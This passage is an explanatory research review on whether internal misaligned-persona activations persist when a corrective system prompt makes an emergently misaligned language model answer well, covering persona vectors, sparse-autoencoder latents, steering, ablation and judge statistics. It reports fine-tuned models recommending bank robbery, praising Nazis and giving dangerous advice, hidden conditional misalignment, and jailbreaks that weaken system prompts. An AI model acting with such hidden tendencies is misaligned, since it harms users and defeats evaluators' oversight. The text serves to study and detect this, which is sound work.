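# Do misaligned-persona activations persist when a system prompt makes a language model behave well?

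## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model that has learned from a narrow set of bad examples can start to misbehave on subjects far from those examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A system prompt, text that a developer places before the conversation to set how the model should behave, can often make such a model answer well again. It is less clear whether the internal patterns that accompany its misbehaviour stay active while it answers well, and what that would show about hidden tendencies if they did.

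Suppose a developer trains a chat model on several thousand medical questions paired with wrong answers. A user who needs money quickly then asks the model for ideas, and its first suggestion is to rob a bank. The developer adds a system prompt describing a careful and honest assistant and repeats the question, and the model suggests freelance work and selling valuables. A researcher records the model's internal activity during this harmless answer and finds that a pattern associated with villainous characters is stronger than in a model not trained on the bad medical data.

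The case is a composite. The bank-robbery response is an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), where it came from the chat model GPT-4o after training on incorrect car-maintenance advice. No published study appears to have taken a misaligned model, given it a corrective system prompt, and then measured its activations along a tested internal direction, though most of these steps have been done separately.

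### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

A language model computes its answers using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining sets the weights by making the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Post-training then adjusts them so that the model answers as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is a further, usually small, round of training on examples chosen for a particular purpose. Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. LoRA freezes an original weight matrix W and adds a small correction to it, giving W + BA, where B and A together have far fewer entries than W. The correction then applies in every conversation.

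Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and the kind of assistant the examples imply seems to matter a good deal.

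Training on bad advice causes broad misalignment at least as effectively as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers in the same fields did not. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, which is a stricter test than whether it gave bad advice. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London also produced the effect with bad medical advice, at higher rates than with insecure code.

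A "misaligned persona" is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour, and different bad datasets produce different versions of it. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six bad datasets. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave a harmful answer to 87–93% of questions when the researchers kept the worst of ten attempts. Given descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system, these models picked the misaligned one as the description of themselves in at least 96% of trials. The model trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to 65% of questions on the same measure, but it picked the aligned description every time.

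Fine-tuning on bad data does not always produce a misaligned model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and got consistent emergent misalignment across repeated runs in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small properties of the training data can make the effect appear or disappear. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained the apparent improvement. Researchers studying how a system prompt affects a misaligned model should first confirm that the model is reliably misaligned without the prompt.

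### Reading and changing activations

A language model represents each token as a long vector of numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations that researchers record. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and uses vectors with 5,120 entries.

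A direction is another vector of the same length. The projection of an activation h onto a direction v measures how far h lies along v:

p = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot product h · v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the projection is 3. A persona direction is a direction associated with a character or trait, and a high projection onto it suggests that the model is representing that character or trait. This evidence is stronger when the direction has been well tested.

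There are two common ways to find such a direction. The simpler is to average the activations over responses that show a trait, then subtract the average over responses that do not. The result is called a persona vector. The other way uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature, or SAE latent, has its own direction. The SAE that Wang and colleagues trained for GPT-4o has about 2.1 million latents, including the "toxic persona" latent, which most strongly steers emergent misalignment in that model.

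These directions exist, at least in part, before any bad fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona directions form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. Nadaf likewise extracted a set of persona directions from an ordinary assistant model before any bad fine-tune. A well-behaved model can therefore show some activity along a misaligned-persona direction, so a raw projection is hard to interpret on its own. The quantity of interest is persisting activation, meaning activity that stays above a matched reference while the outputs look aligned. A natural reference is a model without the misalignment, given the same system prompt and question.

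A projection can show that a pattern accompanies a behaviour. To test whether the pattern contributes to the behaviour, researchers change the activations. Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v, giving h − (h · u)u, where u is v rescaled to length one. If steering an aligned model along v makes it misbehave, and ablating v in a misaligned model makes it behave, that is good evidence that the direction helps produce the behaviour.

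### What a prompt changes and what a fine-tune changes

A fine-tune and a system prompt can push a model's behaviour in opposite directions, but only the fine-tune changes the weights. The probability of an answer y is p(y | s, x; θ), where s is the system prompt, x is the user's message and θ is the weights. The bad medical fine-tune replaces θ with θ′, and the corrective system prompt replaces s but leaves θ′ unchanged. Without that prompt, the model is the same function that recommended robbing a bank, so in that sense the disposition is still there.

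This holds for every misaligned fine-tune under every corrective prompt, so it cannot show whether the disposition is active. Activations depend on both the weights and the input. Similarly, a program may contain a routine that deletes files, but the routine does nothing on a run that never reaches it.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish what they call character, a disposition that a model has learned, from persona, its outward expression. They fine-tuned models on 500 malicious answers that followed a trigger phrase and 500 benign answers to the same questions without it. In the health-domain version of Qwen2.5-14B, projections onto an "evil" persona vector stayed near baseline without the trigger. With the trigger, both the projections and evil behaviour rose sharply, although the weights were the same. The parallel with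 a corrective prompt is imperfect, because these models were trained to behave well without the trigger, whereas the medical model in the opening case was never trained on its corrective prompt.

A persona direction can also become active in a model without any misaligned fine-tuning. Nadaf gave an unmodified model the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. The residual stream over the response differed between the two cases, even though the response tokens were identical.

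OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that bad-advice fine-tuning strengthens latents related to misaligned personas and weakens latents related to the helpful assistant. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, observed similar changes in four open-weight models. In the OpenAI experiments, steering with the strongest assistant latent brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. A corrective system prompt might work in the same way, by restoring the assistant latents while the misaligned-persona latents stay as active as before. Or it might make the misaligned-persona latents less active. The model's answers could look equally good in both cases, so the activations are worth measuring.

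### Three readings of a persisting activation

On the mask reading, a persisting activation means that the prompt hides a misaligned tendency in the weights, and that this tendency is still active while the model answers. Good behaviour then depends on the prompt continuing to hold that tendency back.

On the selection reading, the system prompt makes the model simulate a different character instead of the misaligned one, and any remaining activity along the persona direction does not affect the answer. This reading draws on *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

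On the by-product reading, the activation reflects the wording of the prompt, the subject matter or the general effects of fine-tuning, rather than a tendency to behave badly. For example, a prompt that forbids harmful advice has to mention harmful advice, and that mention could cause the activation. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model can avoid a prohibited output and still keep internal structure related to the suppressed concept.

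### What depends on the answer

The question matters in practice because system prompts often change or disappear after an evaluation, and a model that behaved well with the original prompt may not behave well without it. A company that builds on someone else's model writes its own system prompt, and anyone who downloads open weights can run the model without one.

A system prompt can become less effective as a conversation gets longer, even if the prompt itself doesn't change. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) put increasing amounts of text from old books between a protective system prompt and a jailbreak, a message designed to get round a model's safeguards. The protection weakened as the gap grew, until the model did worse against the jailbreak than it did with no system prompt. Protection from changes to the weights, or to the activations at every token, lasted at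 all the lengths they tried. Their models had not been fine-tuned into misalignment, so the size of the effect may be different when a prompt is restraining a model that has. But the mechanism they propose, that attention to the prompt fades with distance, would apply there too.

A harmless change to a prompt can reveal misalignment that an evaluator's standard questions miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The team then added a system prompt that did not ask for harm but requested the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the insecure-code examples. With this prompt, 22.3% of answers were misaligned in models whose training data had been only 20% insecure code.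 Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. Their models appeared aligned on the standard questions because of how they were trained, not because of a corrective prompt, but in both cases an evaluator cannot test every prompt that a model will meet.

An internal measurement is attractive for that reason. If persisting activation reflects a tendency that another prompt could bring out, measuring it would warn developers of a risk that does not show in the prompted outputs. If the activation is a by-product, the same measurement would raise false alarms about models that are no more dangerous than others, and developers would soon learn to ignore it.

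### The steps of the measurement

Running this measurement, or judging one that someone else has run, involves the following work, in this order:

1. Choose a persona direction, and check by steering and ablation that it drives the misalignment in the model under study.
2. Confirm that the outputs under the corrective system prompt really are aligned, on enough questions and samples to catch rare failures.
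3. Measure the activation under that prompt and subtract the value from the right reference model.
4. Separate activity that belongs to the persona from activity that the words of the prompt produce.
5. Compare the result with the nearest published experiments, allowing for what separates each of them from this test.
6. Test whether the persisting activation marks a hidden tendency, for instance by changing the prompt or intervening on the direction.
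7. Decide which of the three readings fits the results best.
8. State what the finding establishes about the model, and what it leaves open.

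## Choosing a persona direction and checking that it drives misalignment

Researchers have found directions tied to misalignment in at least four ways. All of them compare two sets of activations, and the choice of sets affects what else the direction picks up, such as subject matter or writing style. A direction that responds to medical vocabulary would stay active in the bad-medical-advice model under almost any system prompt, whatever the model's tendencies. Researchers therefore need to test that the direction drives misalignment in the misaligned model before measuring its activation under a corrective prompt.

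### Comparing SAE latents before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent by looking for features that became more active after bad fine-tuning. They trained their SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that exists before post-training, as it processed pretraining documents. Written out, the SAE's approximation of an activation h is

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

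Here dⱼ is the direction of latent j, zⱼ is how active that latent is on the current token, b is a constant vector, and n is about 2.1 million. For each token, this SAE keeps the 64 strongest latents and sets all the others to zero. The search then went as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 questions. Average each latent's activity over all tokens except those of the system message, and compute Δⱼ = (mean zⱼ after fine-tuning) − (mean zⱼ before).
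2. Rank the latents by Δⱼ, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000. The toxic persona latent came tenth, which is why its label is #10.
3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer. Keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and use the highest that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten that most strongly produce misalignment at that strength.
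5. Steer the misaligned models in the opposite direction and check that their misalignment falls.

The steering steps are essential because the size of the increase poorly predicts a latent's influence. The final ten include latents that ranked 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase.

In pretraining documents, latent #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it is most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users flagged as offensive. Wang and colleagues compared 15,000 jailbreak prompts with 15,000 ordinary ones. A jailbreak that told the model to adopt a transgressive persona activated the latent more than an ordinary prompt did about 96% of the time, and more than another kind of jailbreak about 93% of the time. When they steered GPT-4o with the latent, it answered like a comically evil character. These results support the "persona" label, but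 they also mean that the latent responds to text about villains as well as to villainous behaviour.

Latent #10 accounts for only part of the misbehaviour. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent, #31, caused factual errors. Models trained on subtly wrong advice showed more activity in a latent for understatement, while those trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in the sarcasm latents. Tracking only #10 in the medical model could therefore miss much of what fine-tuning strengthened.

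Only 64 latents can be active on a token, so if the toxic persona latent ranks 65th, its activity is recorded as zero even though the activation may still have a sizeable projection onto its direction. A corrective prompt could push the latent out of the top 64 by activating other features more strongly, without removing that component. The projection, however, can overstate the latent's activity, because several misalignment latents have similar directions and activity in one raises the projection onto another. Recording both the activity zⱼ and the projection h · dⱼ is safer.

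Outside researchers cannot run this search on GPT-4o because its weights are private. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models and comes with publicly available SAEs.

### Averaging over contrasting responses

Persona vectors do not require an SAE. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and later papers apply the method with small changes. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the vector for a trait at a given layer as

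v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

Here D⁺ and D⁻ are the responses with and without the trait, and h(x) is the residual stream at that layer averaged over the tokens of response x.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used this method to extract an altruism vector from Qwen 2.5-7B. They wrote five instructions that encourage altruism and five that discourage it, and combined each with 50 moral dilemmas to make 500 prompts. A second model scored each response for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They then averaged the differences at every layer and chose layer 20 for their experiments.

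Extracting an evil vector requires a different kind of instruction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, one of the five instruction pairs contrasts a man called Alex who acts only to make others suffer with an Alex who works for human wellbeing. The study used 20 questions to extract the vector and a separate 20 to evaluate it, which guards against a vector that works only on the questions used to extract it.

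The method fails if the model refuses to act out the bad trait. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so Zeng and colleagues had no responses for D⁺. They instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model. This recovered the trait, although some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. If a model refuses only some of the time, the problem is harder to notice, because the "evil" average will include refusals unless a filter like Sun and Zhang's removes them.

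Even a clean persona vector reflects how the model acts when told to be evil, and a fine-tuned model may misbehave in other ways. One remedy is to take both the misaligned and the aligned responses from a misaligned model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) did this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, using 50 questions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer written by a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on harmful medical advice. They took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers and rescaled it to length one. They warn that the resulting direction may also encode differences in content or style. For example, an answer that recommends robbing a bank differs from one that recommends freelance work in topic as well as intent.

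This variant also needs a model that misbehaves often enough. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, excluded one training run from an experiment because the resulting model gave too few misaligned responses to estimate a direction.

### Subtracting the original model from the fine-tune

The quickest direction to compute is the average change that fine-tuning makes to the activations on the same text:

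v = mean h(x; θ′) − mean h(x; θ)

As before, θ is the original weights and θ′ the misaligned ones. This difference contains everything the fine-tune changed on that text. For the medical model, that would include any persona as well as the subject matter, the length and tone of the training answers, and the general effects of further training.

The persona direction may account for a small part of this difference, which Drake and Eberstadt call drift. They computed the drift for fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-32B and measured its cosine similarity with a direction derived from misaligned and aligned responses. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the instruction-tuned model trained with LoRA on insecure code, it was 0.11. The square of that, about 1%, is the share of the drift's squared length that lies along the persona direction.

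Most of the drift had little to do with bad data. Drake and Eberstadt also built an axis running from the pretrained model to its instruction-tuned version. The fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned version moved back along this axis, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, whether they were trained on insecure code or on harmless, secure code. More than half of the squared length of their drift was therefore a general movement back toward the pretrained model.

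A better comparison for the medical model is a fine-tune on correct answers to the same kind of questions:

v = mean h(x; θ_bad) − mean h(x; θ_good)

The two fine-tunes share a subject and a format, so much of the unwanted change cancels out in the difference between them. That difference could still encode false medical claims more than a malicious character. Computing it on questions unrelated to medicine should reduce that risk.

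### Extracting a persona subspace from the original model

Nadaf's method of giving a model identical response tokens behind a reckless and a careful description of the speaker removes subject matter more directly. The response itself comes from the same model under a neutral system prompt. The difference between the two readings, averaged over its T tokens, is

δ = (1/T) Σ [hₜ(reckless) − hₜ(careful)]

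Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains, including code and extreme sports. For each domain, the differences δ form the columns of a matrix D. A singular value decomposition, D = UΣVᵀ, finds the directions that account for most of the variation among them, and the first four columns of U define a four-dimensional persona subspace. Ablation removes all four directions by replacing h with h − U₄U₄ᵀh, where U₄ is the matrix of those four columns.

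The subspaces from the four domains overlapped heavily, scoring 0.513 on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Nadaf also built subspaces from contrasts in style, such as formal against casual. About 82% of the core shared by the persona subspaces lay outside the core shared by the style subspaces, so style explains only a small part of it.

This method has three limitations. It uses differences between system prompts, so a corrective prompt that describes a careful assistant will shift the reading even in a model with no misalignment. It also starts from the original model, so it cannot capture anything new that fine-tuning created. Finally, the length of the projection onto a subspace, ‖U₄ᵀh‖, has no sign, so a very reckless speaker and a very careful one could both score high. Telling them apart also requires a signed projection, for instance onto the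 average of the differences δ.

### Testing the direction on the misaligned model

Drake and Eberstadt ran the ablation test on a Qwen2.5-32B model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. Ablating the model's own persona direction in a band of layers reduced this rate to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it at about 22%. Ablating the persona direction at every layer reduced it to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent.

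In the steering test, a direction extracted from one model was added to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% with random directions. Adding a sentiment direction of the same size gave 0.38% in one run, which shows that not just any meaningful direction has this effect.

Random directions are a weak control for an ablation test. In a residual stream with 5,120 entries, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/5,120 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A persona direction may account for far more, and removing it could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to misalignment. A stricter control would be a harmless direction that accounts for a similar share. Nadaf acknowledges matching the number of dimensions and the layers but not this share.

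A single random control can also mislead. In each misaligned model, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of five attention heads, which move information between tokens, with those from the original model. They compared each result with those from ten random sets of heads. In the medical model, the chosen heads reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9%, but the random sets reduced it to 33.5% on average, so about a third of the apparent effect came from replacing any heads, whichever ones were chosen. In the financial and sports models, the random sets did not reduce misalignment.

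Both tests need a coherence check, because judges do not usually count garbled answers as misaligned, so damage to the model can look like a reduction in misalignment. When Nadaf steered beyond the planned range of strengths, the measured rate of misalignment fell, yet at the next strength up, 87% of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned. A researcher should report the misalignment rate among all answers, the rate among coherent answers, and the share of answers that were coherent.

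The judge should also assess what an answer recommends, not only how it sounds. Sun and Zhang had their steered model play a game in which it decided how much to pay someone it had harmed. Strong steering towards altruism tripled its altruism ratings but raised the payment by only 50%. Steering might likewise make the medical model sound like a villain without making its advice more dangerous.

### The causal tests of the persona subspace

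Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad data, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when a random subspace was projected out. The persona subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's ordinary assistant character (cosine 0.565), so the projection might have worked by disturbing that character. But the rate was still 0.0% when Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment.

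Adding the subspace to the original model had the opposite effect, raising the share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as the strength increased. At least 98% of answers stayed coherent throughout. A random vector of the same size produced no misalignment at any strength.

These results are good evidence that the subspace can produce misalignment and that fine-tuning would not have misaligned this model without it. They do not show that the subspace affects only misalignment. The model trained without it also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Some of that fall was inevitable because the score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, but the projection may still have stopped the model from representing bad characters of any kind.

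A corrective prompt acts on a model that has already finished training, so ablating the subspace after training is a more relevant test. When Nadaf did this in a misaligned model, misalignment fell by only 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). Either the rest of the misbehaviour reaches the output by other routes, or ablation is less effective at this stage. In both cases, low activity in this subspace under a corrective prompt would not show that the misaligned persona is inactive.

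Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified a small set of features that control misalignment and discouraged the model from strengthening them during training. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data. The result is strong evidence about how misalignment forms, but a researcher studying a finished model still has to validate the direction in that model.

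### Whether a direction transfers between models

Extracting one misalignment direction and using it in every model would save work. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes testing this by taking a direction from one bad-medical-advice model and ablating it in others, including models with much larger LoRA adapters. Haseeb and Tahir cite that work as showing that a direction from one model can suppress misalignment in another. Nadaf compared the activation shifts caused by three misaligned fine-tunes. After removing the part common to all of them, Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

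Drake and Eberstadt found much less agreement. Their directions for models trained on insecure code and on bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.27, and the other pairs of datasets scored between 0.03 and 0.12. They calculated these figures after whitening, a rescaling that gives less weight to directions in which all activations vary a lot. Whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Ablating the code direction in the medical model did not remove its misalignment, which also suggests that the two directions differ.

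The studies differ in model size, training method and the quantity compared, so they may not contradict each other. The safe course is to extract the direction from the model under study, or at least to repeat the steering and ablation tests on it. Drake and Eberstadt found cosines of only 0.75 to 0.84 between directions even when two training runs used the same insecure code.

### The assistant persona latent

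Searching for latents whose activity rises after bad fine-tuning misses those whose activity falls. OpenAI's study of helpful-assistant features used the same SAE but ranked latents by how much their activity decreased, then steered misaligned models with each of the 1,000 latents that fell most. The latent that fell the most, #-1, also restored good behaviour most effectively, with incoherence below 1%. Every other latent that improved behaviour made the answers less coherent.

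Several observations tie latent #-1 to the model's ordinary assistant character. It is most active on the marker that opens each assistant message, where it is also the most active latent in the SAE. In web documents it responds to practical, explanatory writing. Steering with it makes answers clear and neutral, and steering against it makes them whimsical and abstract. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

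Strengthening a misaligned-persona latent in the original model causes misalignment, and weakening it in a misaligned model repairs that model. Many of the best falling latents work in only one direction. Strengthening them repairs a misaligned model, but weakening them in the original model causes little misalignment. OpenAI describes the misaligned-persona latents as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protective features.

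Accepting only directions that pass both tests would therefore discard many protective features, although a corrective prompt may work through them. If the prompt worked by raising #-1, measuring #10 alone would miss the reason for the good behaviour, so both are worth recording.

### When more "evil" activation means less misalignment

In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found that ablating their evil vector drove misalignment above 40%, while amplifying it reduced misalignment below 3%. A second vector, which they built to capture how socially good or bad something is, behaved the same way. They conclude that these directions work as guardrails. The usual assumption is the opposite, that more activity along an evil vector means more misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), for example, says that a model with high activation along the vector will express a wish for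 domination and invite Hitler to dinner.

A reversed vector, with the average of the evil responses subtracted from the average of the good ones, could explain the effect of amplification but is not enough to explain the ablation result. Ablation removes the component along a line, so it has the same effect whichever way the vector points.

The choice of zero could explain both results, even with a vector that correctly points towards evil. Ablation sets the projection to zero, but zero is not necessarily the value of a well-behaved model. Suppose that the original model has an average projection of −8 and the misaligned fine-tune −3. Ablation moves the fine-tune from −3 to 0, further towards evil. If "amplifying" means doubling the existing component, it moves the fine-tune from −3 to −6, closer to the original model. Ablation would then increase misalignment and amplification would reduce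 it, while adding a positive multiple of the vector would still make the model worse. The numbers are invented, but negative projections do occur: Sun and Zhang's model had them on the altruism vector when it received no instruction about altruism. A fairer ablation replaces the projection with its average in a reference model:

h − ((h − μ) · u)u

Here μ is the reference model's mean activation and u is the direction at length one.

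The extraction could also have captured something other than a disposition to do evil. If a safety-trained model refuses some requests to play an evil character, and those refusals enter the positive set, the vector will point partly towards refusal, and amplifying it would make the model refuse more. The vector could also represent recognizing that something is harmful, which a model must do to avoid harm. That would fit the description of these directions as guardrails. Reading the steered answers would help distinguish these cases, since refusals and warnings look very different from villainous speech.

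Strong amplification might also lower the misalignment rate by making answers incoherent, which a coherence check would reveal. Sun and Zhang found a related pattern in which mild steering against altruism made their model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering made it offer more money in two of the games. They suggest that altruism and selfishness may not lie on a single axis.

Steering during training can also have the opposite of the expected effect. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from its misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering along random directions left misalignment at or below the starting rate. Their explanation is that training compensates for the steering by pushing the model harder towards the persona. Such compensation seems less likely to explain the guardrail result, because Aneja and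 colleagues report that vectors from an instruction-tuned model regulate misalignment in models already corrupted by fine-tuning.

Mistaking the sign of a vector's effect on misalignment would reverse the interpretation of a persisting activation. If an evil vector protects against misalignment in the medical model, high activation under the corrective prompt would suggest that the protection is working, but a researcher who assumed the usual sign would report a hidden danger.

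The researcher can determine the direction's sign by steering the misaligned model, without its corrective prompt, at several positive and negative strengths. The small strengths matter most because they keep the activations within the range that the model reaches on its own. The researcher should then fix the direction, its sign and the layer before measuring anything under the corrective prompt, as Nadaf did by saving the persona subspace before any of the misaligned models existed. Otherwise, the researcher could too easily choose whichever layer or latent happens to stay active.

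## Confirming that the prompted outputs really are aligned

To show that misaligned-persona activations persist during good behaviour, a researcher needs to know how often the model still misbehaves under the corrective prompt and the lowest rate the test could have detected. If the medical model still recommends a robbery once in every 50 answers, activity along the persona direction would be unsurprising, because the model is still openly misaligned some of the time.

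### How judges score an answer

Most studies of emergent misalignment use a protocol from Betley and colleagues. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The coherence threshold keeps garbled text from being counted as misaligned.

Studies calculate the rate of misaligned answers differently. The usual protocol divides by the number of coherent answers, while Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, divide by the number of all prompts they tested. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned a model on harmless data about aesthetic preferences and sampled 150 answers to each of eight questions. Of the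 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent and 54 of those were misaligned, which is 5.9% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers.

The same experiment shows that a misalignment rate of a few percent doesn't necessarily mean the model has a malicious persona, since the training data contained nothing malicious. Wang and colleagues likewise measured 7% "misalignment" in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and no bad fine-tuning. The misaligned answers fell into a few narrow categories, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

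Judges also make mistakes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored 200 answers by hand for how evil they were, and their scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.60. Changing the threshold also changes the measured misalignment rate, though it rarely reverses a comparison. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) recomputed its results from 509,453 scored answers with alignment thresholds from 20 to 40, and the effect kept the same direction in over 96% of runs. Showing that a corrective prompt reduces misalignment is therefore easier than showing that it brings the rate close to zero, which a claim about persisting activation requires.

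Researchers should treat refusals separately, because a prompt that made the medical model refuse every question would score perfectly on alignment without showing that the model gives good advice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count a refusal as aligned when the request is harmful, but exclude refusals when comparing answers with a known fact. They also report the refusal rate, and a researcher testing a corrective prompt should do the same.

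### Why the question set matters

The standard test uses eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Betley and colleagues also used a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Nadaf points out that the same insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight questions and 6% on the 48. If one study reports 20% without a corrective prompt and another reports 6% with one, the prompt may have done nothing, because different questions could account for the gap. The prompted and unprompted conditions therefore need the same questions, judge and thresholds.

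Part of the difference between question sets comes from how closely the questions resemble the training data. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on 822 prompts from real chat logs, each of which a model could plausibly answer harmfully. They measured each prompt's distance from the average training prompt using the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models' answers to more distant prompts tended to be less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A set of distant questions could therefore make almost any corrective prompt look successful.

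For the medical model, the set should include medical questions. Studies of emergent misalignment often leave out the training subject because they test whether bad behaviour has spread beyond it. Here the researcher is checking whether the model behaves well, so dangerous medical advice should count as a failure.

A clean result on the eight questions can also miss whole kinds of misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured the change in each behaviour as

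Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. A value of 1 means that the behaviour became as common as it could be. On the standard eight questions, the models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, yet Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Models trained on a set of bad mathematics answers also scored 0.00, with a Δ of 0.31 for deception. The eight questions did track the overall amount of misbehaviour well (correlation 0.84), so they are a reasonable first check, but they are not enough to establish that a model is aligned.

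### What zero misaligned answers establish

Suppose that the medical model gives no misaligned answers in n independent samples under its corrective prompt. If its true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of n sampled answers is misaligned, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Nadaf found no misaligned answers among 400 from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.75%. At that rate, a service answering a million questions a day would give 7,500 misaligned answers. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with none misaligned. These figures assume that the judge catches every misaligned answer. If it catches only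 half, the bound doubles.

Repeated samples of one question weaken the bound further. For eight questions with 50 answers each, 0.75% is a fair bound on the average rate for those eight questions. It is too low as a bound for questions in general, because a model may be safe on these eight and dangerous on a ninth. A common correction replaces n with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

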